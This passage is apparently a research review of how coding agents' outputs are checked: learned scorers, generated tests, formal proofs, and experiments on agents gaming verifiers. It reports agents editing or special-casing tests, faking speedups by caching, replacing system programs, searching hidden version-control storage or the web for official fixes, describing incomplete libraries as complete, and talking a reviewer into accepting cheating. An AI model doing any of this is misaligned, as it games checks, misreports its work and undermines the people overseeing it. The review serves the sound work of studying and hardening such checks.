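With an imperfect scorer, the true quality of the selected program can rise and then fall as the number of candidates, N, grows. Suppose 30% of an agent's programs are correct, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but have a feature that the scorer overrates. The scorer always ranks the overrated programs first, then the correct ones, then the rest. The system delivers a correct program if the N candidates include at least one correct program and no overrated ones, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.69^N$.

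| Candidates | Chance of delivering a correct program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

Extra candidates mostly help by supplying a correct program until there are about ten, after which they mostly raise the chance that one will be overrated. The agent writes the same mix of programs throughout, so the decline comes entirely from how the final program is chosen.

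*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this rise and fall and tested a remedy. The experiments used mathematics and general reasoning questions, not code, and generated answers with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. With a general-purpose scorer, accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

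The remedy applies pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning, by lowering the scores of unusual answers. The researchers trained a small network on typical answers to predict the scorer's internal representation of each one. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it has seen, so its error indicates how unusual the answer is. The adjusted score is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

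where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one example, a long and wrong answer ranked first out of 1,000 under the original scorer and 996th after the adjustment.

| Problems | Scorer alone: peak, then at 512 | Scorer with penalty: peak, then at 512 | Penalty alone: peak, then at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
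| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets. On the two harder sets it worked better without the scorer, which suggests that the scorer made results worse there on balance. The researchers had trained the network only on answers to school mathematics problems, so the benefit carried over to unfamiliar questions.

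The penalty may not work on gamed code, because the network learns what is typical from the generator's own answers. A lookup table would look unusual from an agent that rarely writes one, but if an agent often games its tests, the network would learn to treat gaming as typical. The penalty could also lower the score of a correct program that uses an uncommon method.

### A learned scorer for code

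Some evidence on code is more favourable, at least for small numbers of candidates. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on about 52,600 pairs of programs for problems from a collection with carefully checked tests. In each pair, one program passed every test for a problem and the other failed at least one. The researchers also added programs written for a different problem as bad examples, so that the scorer would not reward code that looked good but did not address the problem.

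The scorer was then used to pick one of eight programs for each problem in four sets of coding problems. Its picks were correct about 43% or 44% of the time on average (the paper gives both figures), compared with about 41% for two existing scorers. This was similar to CURE's result, which comes from writing eight tests per problem and keeping the program that passes the most. The scorer took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose, and CURE took 3.20. Neither time includes writing the candidate programs, so the tenfold speedup applies only to the checking.

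The scorer also worked with other generators. On a set of contest problems, choosing from eight candidates raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's success rate from 18.4% to 25.1% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 15.9% to 21.8%.

When the researchers gave the scorer one correct and one incorrect program, it scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. These programs came from the same model and problem collection as its training pairs, so the figure may overstate its accuracy. The incorrect programs it ranked first were 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first, and contained 37% more keywords associated with algorithms. One problem was to count the swaps needed to move all the black balls to the right. A short, correct program scored 3.97, while a program more than twice as long that moved them to the left scored 7.53.

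A larger search could exploit a preference for length, because more candidates will include more long, elaborate wrong programs. Zhu and colleagues tested at most eight candidates. In the worked example above, accuracy is still rising at eight, so their results can't rule out a later decline.

### Choosing programs with generated tests

A system can also write new tests and use them to choose among the candidates. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write both the programs and the tests. The model writes N programs, then looks at each one and writes a test that might break it. The system runs every program on every test and keeps the program that passes the most tests.

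The researchers trained the model in two stages to write tests. In the first stage, it earned a reward for any new test whose expected output matched the output of a known correct solution. In the second, the test also had to make a particular wrong program fail. Starting with the harder goal did not work well because the model almost never met it and so had little to learn from.

The table shows how often the system chose a correct program when it had no ready-made tests. All the programs come from the trained 7-billion-parameter model.

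| How the system chose a program | TACO problems, 16 candidates | LiveCodeBench problems, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, one attempt | 24.1% | 37.0% |
| Learned scorer | 31.1% | 43.0% |
| Tests from another model, CodeRM-8B | 23.7% | 41.7% |
| Its own tests, one per candidate | 35.4% | 48.8% |
| Its own tests, four per candidate | 36.4% | 50.5% |

The model's own tests gave the best results on both sets. Tests from CodeRM-8B did slightly worse on TACO than taking a single attempt, so poor tests can be useless. Increasing the number of tests per candidate from one to four added only 1 or 2 points. This model needs about a third as many tokens to write a test as to write a program, so four tests per candidate use more tokens than the programs.

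Training made much of the difference. Before it, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 5.6% of the TACO problems in one attempt and 5.8% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs. After training, it solved 12.3% and 20.5%. Training the small model only to write programs raised its single-attempt score to 11.2%, but choosing with its own tests added less than a percentage point, so getting better at writing code did not automatically make it a good tester.

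When Xu and colleagues increased the number of candidates, the learned scorer became less stable, while choosing with tests from the trained model continued to help. This is some evidence that the rise and fall seen in mathematics can also occur in code, although the scorer was not specialised for code.

### When more tests improve the choice

Xu and colleagues derive a condition under which more tests make the choice more reliable. Let $u$ be the share of tests with a wrong expected output. Let $d$ be the share that have the right expected output and expose a given wrong program, taking the wrong candidate that is hardest to expose. If $d$ is greater than $u$, at least one of the N candidates is correct, and the tests are independent, then with K tests in total

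$$P(\text{wrong program chosen}) \le (N-1)\,e^{-K(d-u)^2/2}$$

The limit on the right shrinks exponentially as tests are added, but it is loose. With 16 candidates and a difference of 0.3 between $d$ and $u$, it exceeds 100% until there are more than 60 tests, so it can't explain the gains from 16 tests in the main TACO experiment. Tests from a single model are also unlikely to be independent.

The leap-year function shows why $d$ has to exceed $u$. Suppose the tester believes that every fourth year is a leap year and writes ten tests, two of which wrongly count 1900 as a leap year. The correct program passes eight and the mistaken one passes all ten. With 100 tests in the same proportions, the correct program passes 80 and the mistaken one passes 100. Here $u$ is 0.2 and $d$ is 0, so adding tests only widens the margin by which the wrong program is chosen.

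Ready-made tests can provide some protection against this. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% when solutions were chosen using each problem's own public tests, 43.0% using generated tests alone, and 46.2% using both. After training, adding the public tests to the generated ones raised the score from 48.8% to 54.8%.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues measured how often the chosen program was correct, but didn't count gaming. Most of the programs it replaced probably had ordinary bugs. New tests should also expose memorised answers, but they may miss exploits that interfere with the software running them, such as the always-equal object in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

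### More reasoning by the generator

Developers can also give the generator more compute to reason before it answers, which it might use to check its work or to find a way around the tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares low and high reasoning effort in eight settings, three of which it classes as coding. In two of these three, a model had three attempts at a contest problem with one faulty test and saw the test results after each failure. A program that passed every test, including the faulty one, counted as gaming. In the third, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. An invented summary that passed an automatic check counted as gaming.

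All six models gamed more often on average with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models. For the two Claude models, gaming was highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. Every model gamed less with more effort in at least one setting. These models, which include o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer current, and none of the settings involved a long coding task.

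Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a clearer effect from training models to reason. They compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The relative increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

Some of these increases may reflect greater ability to game, with no change in willingness. To pass every test in a hard contest problem, a model has to solve the real problem and also satisfy the faulty test. The researchers also note that models without the reasoning training sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to be able to game them. For the contest problems, one could check this by measuring how often programs that passed all the sound tests also passed the faulty one.

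## Experiments with stronger, hidden and formally proved checks

Using extra compute for more search and reasoning leaves the check and any gaps in it unchanged. Developers can instead use that compute to strengthen the check.

### Adding tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a well-known early attempt at stronger checks. It raised the average number of tests per HumanEval exercise from under ten to 764. ChatGPT wrote some test inputs, a program altered them to produce many more, and the researchers compared each submission's outputs with those of a reference solution. With the added tests, GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Of the 164 original reference solutions, 18 were wrong, including one that didn't accept December 31 as a valid date.

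Most of the new tests were unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues kept only enough tests to run every branch of the code, about 11 per exercise, GPT-4 scored 86.0%. When they chose tests that had exposed other models' wrong programs, about 14 per exercise were enough to lower its score to 78.7%. Models often fail on the same inputs, so tests that expose one model's mistakes often expose another's.

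Later work adds tests to SWE-bench Verified, whose original tests come from the developers' own fixes for its 500 software issues. The original tests confirm that the developers' fix works, but they were not designed to reject every wrong fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. A model then wrote more tests, first for code that the existing tests never ran and then to catch deliberately wrong patches that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

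In one task, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion.

As with EvalPlus, tests aimed at particular wrong programs helped more than tests that ran more of the code. The initial generated tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not yet been run raised this to 198, and adding tests against the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

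Some of the rejected patches may be correct. In 53 tasks, Yu and colleagues found new tests that required details of the developers' fix, and they revised or removed those tests. Without those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. The 53 tasks make up 10.6% of the 500 tasks, which the researchers call the false-negative rate. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with problematic tests, not the share of correct patches rejected.

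Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, made small changes to the developers' fixes and found that the tests for 77% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong variant. This shows how many test suites have gaps, but not how often agents write wrong code that the tests miss. Adding new tests lowered the success rates of ten leading agents by only 4.2% to 9.0%. The researchers kept a new test only if it accepted rewritten versions of the developers' fix that behaved the same way, which may partly explain why their estimate is lower than Yu and colleagues'.

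Most of these wrong patches are probably honest mistakes. SWE-bench agents normally see the issue but not the tests, so they can't fit their code to the tests unless they find the tests some other way. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Existing tests also produce many false rejects. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks used for training. They had two models from different companies judge the tests against the issue. They counted a suspected false reject only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue, and a suspected false accept only if a script showed that the patch had broken existing behaviour.

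Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. One issue called for a warning without specifying its text, but the test required the original developers' exact sentence. Of 1,854 passing patches from a small model, 26% were judged wrong and another 37% were undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches judged wrong without seeing the verdicts. One found 10 wrong and the other found 12, so some of the 26% may be correct. However, the rule used to judge patches misses those that fix only part of the problem.

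Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests. These caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample from training, so most of the new errors differed from those already found. In two comparisons, a model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than one trained without them.

False rejects can also distort benchmark scores. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a model to flag SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests may demand more than the issue states. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The gap exceeded 50 percentage points at every difficulty level, but it doesn't by itself prove that the failing patches were correct.

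Reliable examples for measuring both errors are hard to find. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 82,579 patches for evaluating new test suites, but it labels a patch correct if it passes the official tests. A new suite would therefore score lower for rejecting a wrong patch that those tests accepted.

### Tests that contradict the task

A patch that fails an added test may be gamed or mistaken. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the written task. For the leap-year function, they could change the expected answer for 1900 to yes, or keep the correct test and add another that expects the opposite. They told agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any agent whose program passes must have violated the instructions.

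They altered 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 hard contest problems, and allowed up to ten submissions with feedback on failed tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the developers' fixes no longer passed. They had no reference solutions for the contest problems, so a few may still have been solvable without gaming the tests.

The scores are for models from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered answer and 54% of those that had contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems that had one altered answer. Claude models mainly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing and code that gives different answers to the same input.

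Zhong and colleagues then changed what the agents could see and do:

| Change | Gaming on the altered SWE-bench tasks | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to near zero | Falls |
| Make the tests read-only | Falls, most clearly for models that edit tests | About the same as with full access |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Falls from 38% to 33% on average | Falls from 83% to 80% on average |
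| Let the agent stop and ask for a human | Falls from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1 | Falls slightly |

Hiding the tests works because an agent can't match a wrong answer it doesn't know about. But the near-zero rate counts only programs that passed, so it doesn't show that the agents stopped trying to game the tests. In the read-only condition, the researchers undid any changes to the tests before scoring, so attempts to edit them failed. Other methods, such as special-casing, still worked, and the overall rate doesn't show whether agents that would have edited the tests switched to them.

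The results with the option to stop are better evidence that gaming itself declined, because a run that ends with a request for help delivers no gamed program. The agent may still have tried to game the tests earlier in the run.

Instructions also made a large difference on the contest problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 and o3 each gamed the tests more than 85% of the time when told to implement the specification and pass all the tests. Telling them to stop and explain any faulty test instead lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. These instructions made no significant difference to success on the original problems. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser instruction raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

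Hiding tests offers less protection if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

Gaming that passes the tests may also get past a reviewer. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models the records of successful cheating attempts. The models detected 86% to 89% of the attempts on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent had claimed that behaviour contradicting the task was for backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

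### Agents that attack and repair a verifier

Developers can also use agents to look for weaknesses in a verifier before other agents exploit them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first asked three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the verifiers' code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Common methods included reading answers from unprotected files and replacing system programs with imitations. Because the researchers asked the models to cheat, the 16% measures how many tasks an agent could game, not how often agents do so unprompted.

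*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset of the records of these attacks, which covers 331 environments. The researchers also tested whether a model could tell the 3,632 gamed runs from honest ones. It rated a random gamed run as more suspicious than a random honest one 97% of the time when it could see the agent's reasoning, and 92% of the time when it could not.

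Zhong and colleagues used three agents in a loop to repair the verifiers. A hacker tried to pass without doing the task, and a fixer changed the verifier to block the exploit. A solver then attempted the task honestly, and the change stayed only if the solver still passed. The loop repeated until the hacker failed or the budget ran out. The hacker could read the verifier's code, and fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs.

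They tested the loop on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench. Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. To test the repairs, they used a stronger attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the verifier's code.

| Attempts that passed the verifier | KernelBench: before, after | Terminal Bench: before, after |
|---|---|---|
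| Attacks using published exploits | 62%, 0% | 50%, 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76%, 0% | 39%, 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98%, 98% | 76%, 65% |

On Terminal Bench, the repaired verifiers still let many attacks through, and they rejected more of the honest attempts than the original verifiers did. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the repaired verifier compared the agent's calculations with a reference. This blocked programs that faked success, but also legitimate solutions that used a different formula. Some of the other newly rejected attempts may have contained real faults that the original verifiers missed.

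The KernelBench result also needed an extra step. Its loop used a single reference solution in place of the solver. The reference didn't use the standard way of loading custom graphics code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked it. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. The researchers then showed the fixer these failures and had it relax the checks, which restored the pass rate for honest attempts without letting any of the attacks through.

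The 0% figure comes from attacking programs that the researchers generated once and ran unchanged against each version of the verifier, so these attackers could not adapt to the repairs. The hacker inside the loop, which could adapt, had not run out of new exploits after 14 rounds.

A verifier also can't check something that leaves no visible trace. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

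Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, used similar attacks while building a benchmark of 69 long tasks. In one attack, a program stored results and returned them when inputs repeated. It appeared to speed up a cryptographic function 194-fold, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call. Other attacks tampered with the score or used existing software to do the work. After each successful attack, the researchers added a check and tested it against both the attack and the reference solutions.

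The same benchmark gives agents public tests to run while they work and usually grades them on different, hidden ones. In one task, an agent built a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every public test but got the sizes of some elements wrong. The public tests included only 2 cases of that kind, and the hidden tests, which included 22, caught what looks like an ordinary mistake.

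### Proofs and weak specifications

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover every input. In languages such as Dafny, developers write a precondition that inputs must meet and a postcondition that the result must meet. A proof checker then tries to prove that the code meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so it never accepts code that violates this formal specification. A table of memorised answers would fail because the code must also be correct on every other input that meets the precondition. For this guarantee to hold, developers have to ban commands that tell the checker to assume something without proof.

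The remaining risk is that the specification doesn't describe what the user wants. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a non-empty list, such as 5, 3 and 7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the first specification below as an example of one that is too weak.

| What the specification requires of the result | A program that provably meets it | Result for 5, 3, 7 |
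|---|---|---|
| It is at least 0 | Always return 0 | 0 |
| It is at least as large as every number in the list | Return the largest number plus one | 8 |
| It is also one of the numbers in the list | Return the largest number | 7 |

Only the last specification rules out every wrong program. A specification can also be vacuous, so that any program passes, for example if its postcondition is always true or if no input meets its precondition. It can also be wrong. If the formal specification for the leap-year function says that every fourth year is a leap year, the checker will accept the mistaken program and reject the correct one. Running the proof checker again won't reveal any of these problems.

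Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing system that has a model write Dafny code and then translates it to Python. They ran it on HumanEval with Claude Opus 4.7. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, so the checker had proved properties such as termination but not that the answers were right. At least 22% of the accepted programs failed the extended EvalPlus tests. The examples in the prompt also lacked postconditions, so the model may have been copying them rather than avoiding a harder proof.

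The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, as did 14.8% of 1,545 on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of the failures. Only 52% of attempts on the first set and 22% on the second produced a fully verified program.

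A correct program may also be verified against a specification that is too weak. On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 41% of them passed further checks, including whether the postcondition rejected known wrong outputs.

Other studies find similar but smaller problems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests models on writing code and proofs for given specifications. A manual inspection of randomly chosen successes found that about 9% of their specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. When the specification was weak, models sometimes gave trivial solutions that technically passed the check.

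Vacuous specifications are probably easier to catch than weak ones. *AxDafny* (2026) tested for vacuous specifications by trying programs that did nothing or returned a constant, and none of these programs passed. A constant program would expose the first specification in the table above, but not the second. A model reviewer had flagged 14 of *AxDafny*'s 250 specifications (5.6%) as not matching the written problem, and the researchers corrected these before release. *Re:Form* (2025) analyzed 115 failures of a small model that writes Dafny and found 60 weak specifications and only 4 trivial ones.

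People make these mistakes too. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites earlier work that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which let a wrong program pass. *DafnyCert* shows that a specification is weak by taking two programs that both meet it and running them on an input that exposes the weakness. For the second specification above, one program could return 7 and the other 8.

Tests can also help to check a specification. In Dafny, a proof about code that calls a function relies on the function's postcondition, not on its body. If a function correctly returns the largest of its inputs but its postcondition guarantees only that the result is at least 0, the checker can't prove a test's assertion that the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is 7. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used this method on 110 programs, and the tests exposed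 every specification defect the researchers knew of. In a few cases, including some where the postcondition was too strong, they had to add tests that should fail. But *VerusEval* (2026) notes that concrete examples cover only some of a program's behaviour, so a specification that passes them can still be wrong elsewhere.

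## Experiments that track whether gaming changes form

Detecting whether a new check shifts gaming from one form to another requires runs with and without the check, and counts of several forms of gaming in both. Few experiments have all of this. Several have only part, and some change the agent's access or instructions instead of the check.

### A library missing from its own demonstration

In their data-table experiment, Ma and colleagues compared agents that could run the tests with agents that could not. The agents had to reproduce the behaviour of Microsoft's table, written for the React web framework, as a reusable library in another framework, Angular. The original table served as the specification. It passes all 222 tests, and a correct copy would too. The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

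A library does nothing visible until a program uses it, so the tests ran in a browser against a demonstration page. Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them freely and was told that they were a development aid, not the goal. In the third, it was told, without that caution, to run the tests, fix whatever failed, and stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

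| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Runs with an unused or missing component |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

The score of 161 came from a run in which GPT had access to the tests but never ran them.

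The last column comes from an audit of four components: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each, the researchers looked for working code in the library and checked whether the demonstration page called it. They counted a component as unused if the page used its own copy instead, and as missing if the library had no working code for it. In the 12 runs with access to the tests, 12 of the 48 components were unused and 8 were missing. One GPT run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, although its closing message described standalone table components.

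Ma and colleagues confirmed the audit by replacing the library function that did a component's work with one that did nothing, then rerunning that component's tests. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the page wasn't using the library. The same change in a Claude run with a working library made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling all 12 unused components this way changed no test results, while tests failed for each of the three working components they disabled.

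Access to the tests clearly helped with the behaviour they covered, since agents without access left 33 to 74 tests failing. Four Claude runs with access achieved both a perfect score and an intact library, so passing the tests didn't require the shortcut. But in 3 of the 12 runs, the library lacked behaviour that the demonstration page showed. In 4 others, the library had its own code for all four components, but the tests never reached some of that code.

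This isn't quite displacement, because the agents without tests had not gamed anything. They had left work unfinished, which lowered their scores. In those seven runs, the problem was instead missing or untested library code, which the score could not reflect.

Ma and colleagues decline to call this reward hacking and leave open whether the agents acted in bad faith. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it was aiming at the tests. But the closing messages that described a complete library might mean that the agents hadn't noticed the problem.

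The comparison with the first condition is incomplete. None of the six agents without tests built a demonstration page, so to score each library, the researchers wrote a page that used it. Those runs could not contain an unused component, because the agent had no page in which to put a second copy. A component could still have been missing, and arguably one was. A Claude library had no code for arrow-key navigation, though the audit passed it. Asking agents to build a demonstration page without giving them the tests would show how much of the effect comes from the page itself.

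The caution may have helped, especially with Claude, which had the problem in none of three runs with the caution and two of three without it. GPT had the problem in two of three runs with the caution and all three without it, and the one GPT run that avoided the problem never used the tests. The combined difference, two of six runs with the caution against five of six without it, could easily be chance, and the two sets of instructions also differed in several other ways.

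Even the intact libraries lacked work that the tests didn't measure. The three Claude agents without access to the tests each wrote 10 or 11 files of unit tests and prepared the library for publication. None of the six Claude agents with access did either. Wang and Huang's model predicts this kind of neglect when a check covers only part of the work, but it assumes a fixed amount of effort. Here the agents with access neglected this work even though they ran for much longer, 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27.

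### Cutting off access to the answer

Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, so an agent may be able to find the official fix online. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do without network access. They ran three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each, with the network on and off. They had removed later changes from each project's local history, so the fix was not on the machine.

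Three model judges read each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had looked for the official fix, where it had looked, and whether this had helped. They also counted writing code from a remembered version of the fix as a shortcut. The table shows the share of runs in which a shortcut succeeded.

| Model | Any shortcut: network on, off | Fix found online: network on, off | Fix recalled from memory: network on, off |
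|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8%, 25.2% | 28.4%, 0% | 16.0%, 25.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 71.2%, 23.9% | 60.4%, 0% | 13.1%, 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 79.2%, 34.0% | 63.7%, 0% | 20.7%, 33.9% |

These are percentages of all runs, so recall rose in number, not only as a share of shortcuts. For Qwen, it rose from about 186 runs in 900 to about 305. The displacement was only partial, because total successful shortcuts fell by 42% to 66%. The share of runs with any attempt barely changed (90.1% and 91.0% for Qwen), so cutting off the network mainly stopped attempts from succeeding.

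Recall inflates a benchmark score, but a user who only wants a bug fixed may not mind that the agent remembered the fix.

Recall is also hard to identify, because the judges have to infer it from what the agent writes as it works. Two of the researchers labelled 400 Qwen runs. Under the ordinary prompt, they agreed with the judges about success in 93% of runs with the network on, but only 70% with it off. In the runs without a network, the researchers found a successful shortcut in 24% and the judges in 30%, so the judges may have overcounted recall. With the network on, recall may look rarer than it is, because an agent that has downloaded the fix has less reason to mention remembering it.

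On a second benchmark, DeepSWE, DeepSeek's successful shortcuts rose from 17.4% to 24.0% of runs with the network off, because recall rose from 2.9% to 24.0%. But the judges disagreed on a quarter of those runs, and the share in which the agent used a shortcut and passed the tests stayed at 7.7%. The other two models had no successful shortcuts without a network.

Ludwig and colleagues also told agents to write an original solution. They listed the forbidden sources, including memory, and threatened to discard any solution that relied on them. With the network on, the judges then found successful shortcuts in only 4% to 9% of SWE-bench Multilingual runs. Recall from memory and downloads both fell, so by this count the instruction reduced gaming without moving it elsewhere.

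Human labels showed that the judges missed most of the shortcuts that remained under this instruction. In the sample of Qwen runs with both the instruction and network access, the researchers found successful shortcuts in 33% of runs, while the judges found them in 10%. Without the instruction, both found them in about 90%, so the instruction evidently reduced shortcuts. The sample favoured tasks whose results varied between conditions, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

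Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied agents that had no way to find the answer. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked the network, removed later changes from the project history and let the agents read files but not edit them. The study sorts their searches into three levels:

- Later versions: the agent looks for changes made to the project after the task's starting point.
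- Hidden storage: it searches the version-control system's internal files for deleted changes.
- The rest of the machine: it looks through system folders, installed packages and temporary files for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 searched in at least one of these ways. Claude Opus 4.8 only looked up installed packages while fixing a build problem, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. In one run on a Linux bug, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looked for another copy of the source code on the machine, then for later changes, deleted changes, an online copy and cached packages. It found nothing and settled on its own plan. At least one model searched on every task except two, which were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file-type label.

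Gui describes this as escalation, but the study has no runs in which the answer was available, so we can't tell how much further agents searched because it was missing. The comparison by Ludwig and colleagues suggests that at least some of the searching is a response to failure. When they turned off the network, the share of Qwen runs that searched the local project history for the fix rose from 20% to 39%, although none of these searches succeeded. Gui also counts recall from memory as honest work, so Gui's study could not have detected the main shift Ludwig and colleagues found.

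In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which included an unhardened environment, the most effective single hardening measure cut exploits by 41.5%, while all the measures together cut them by 87.7%. The gap may arise because agents switch to another exploit when they lose the first, or because different runs relied on different exploits from the start. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counts of each exploit under each measure.

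### Telling the agent that someone will check

A review that the agent doesn't know about can catch gaming but can't discourage it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) instead told the agent about a review before it started work. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*, whose altered tests contradict the written problem, so every pass is gaming. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, each time with a special case. All 39 had a single altered answer, and the model never passed a task with two contradictory tests, which one special case can't satisfy.

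Ghosh then added one sentence to the prompt and reran 60 of the tasks with an altered answer. Sonnet also attempted 30 of the original, solvable problems under each condition.

| What the added sentence told the agent | Impossible tasks gamed, of 60 | Original problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will check the full transcript for cheating | 8 | 29 |
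| A person will review the work and test results | 6 | 28 |
| The session is recorded | 6 | 29 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 | 28 |

All four reductions were statistically significant. Thirty original problems are only enough to rule out a large drop in honest performance. The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so the notices may work partly by reminding the model what the user wants. Ghosh's data can't separate the effect of this reminder from the effect of expecting to be caught.

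Ghosh also tested whether the remaining gaming would move out of sight. Ghosh kept the notice that the session was recorded and gave the agent a second command-line tool, which the prompt falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet gamed 4 of the 60 tasks in this condition. In new runs alongside it, Sonnet gamed 6 with the recording notice alone and 24 with neither the notice nor the second tool. Sonnet used the supposedly private tool in 7 runs, for brute-force searches and to read the tests, but did not write any of the four gamed programs with it.

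This rules out a large shift to the private tool but not a moderate one. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a full return to the original rate of gaming, but only a 41% chance of detecting an increase half that size. The private tool also offered little concealment, because a special case has to be in the submitted program, where a reviewer can see it no matter which tool the agent used to write it.

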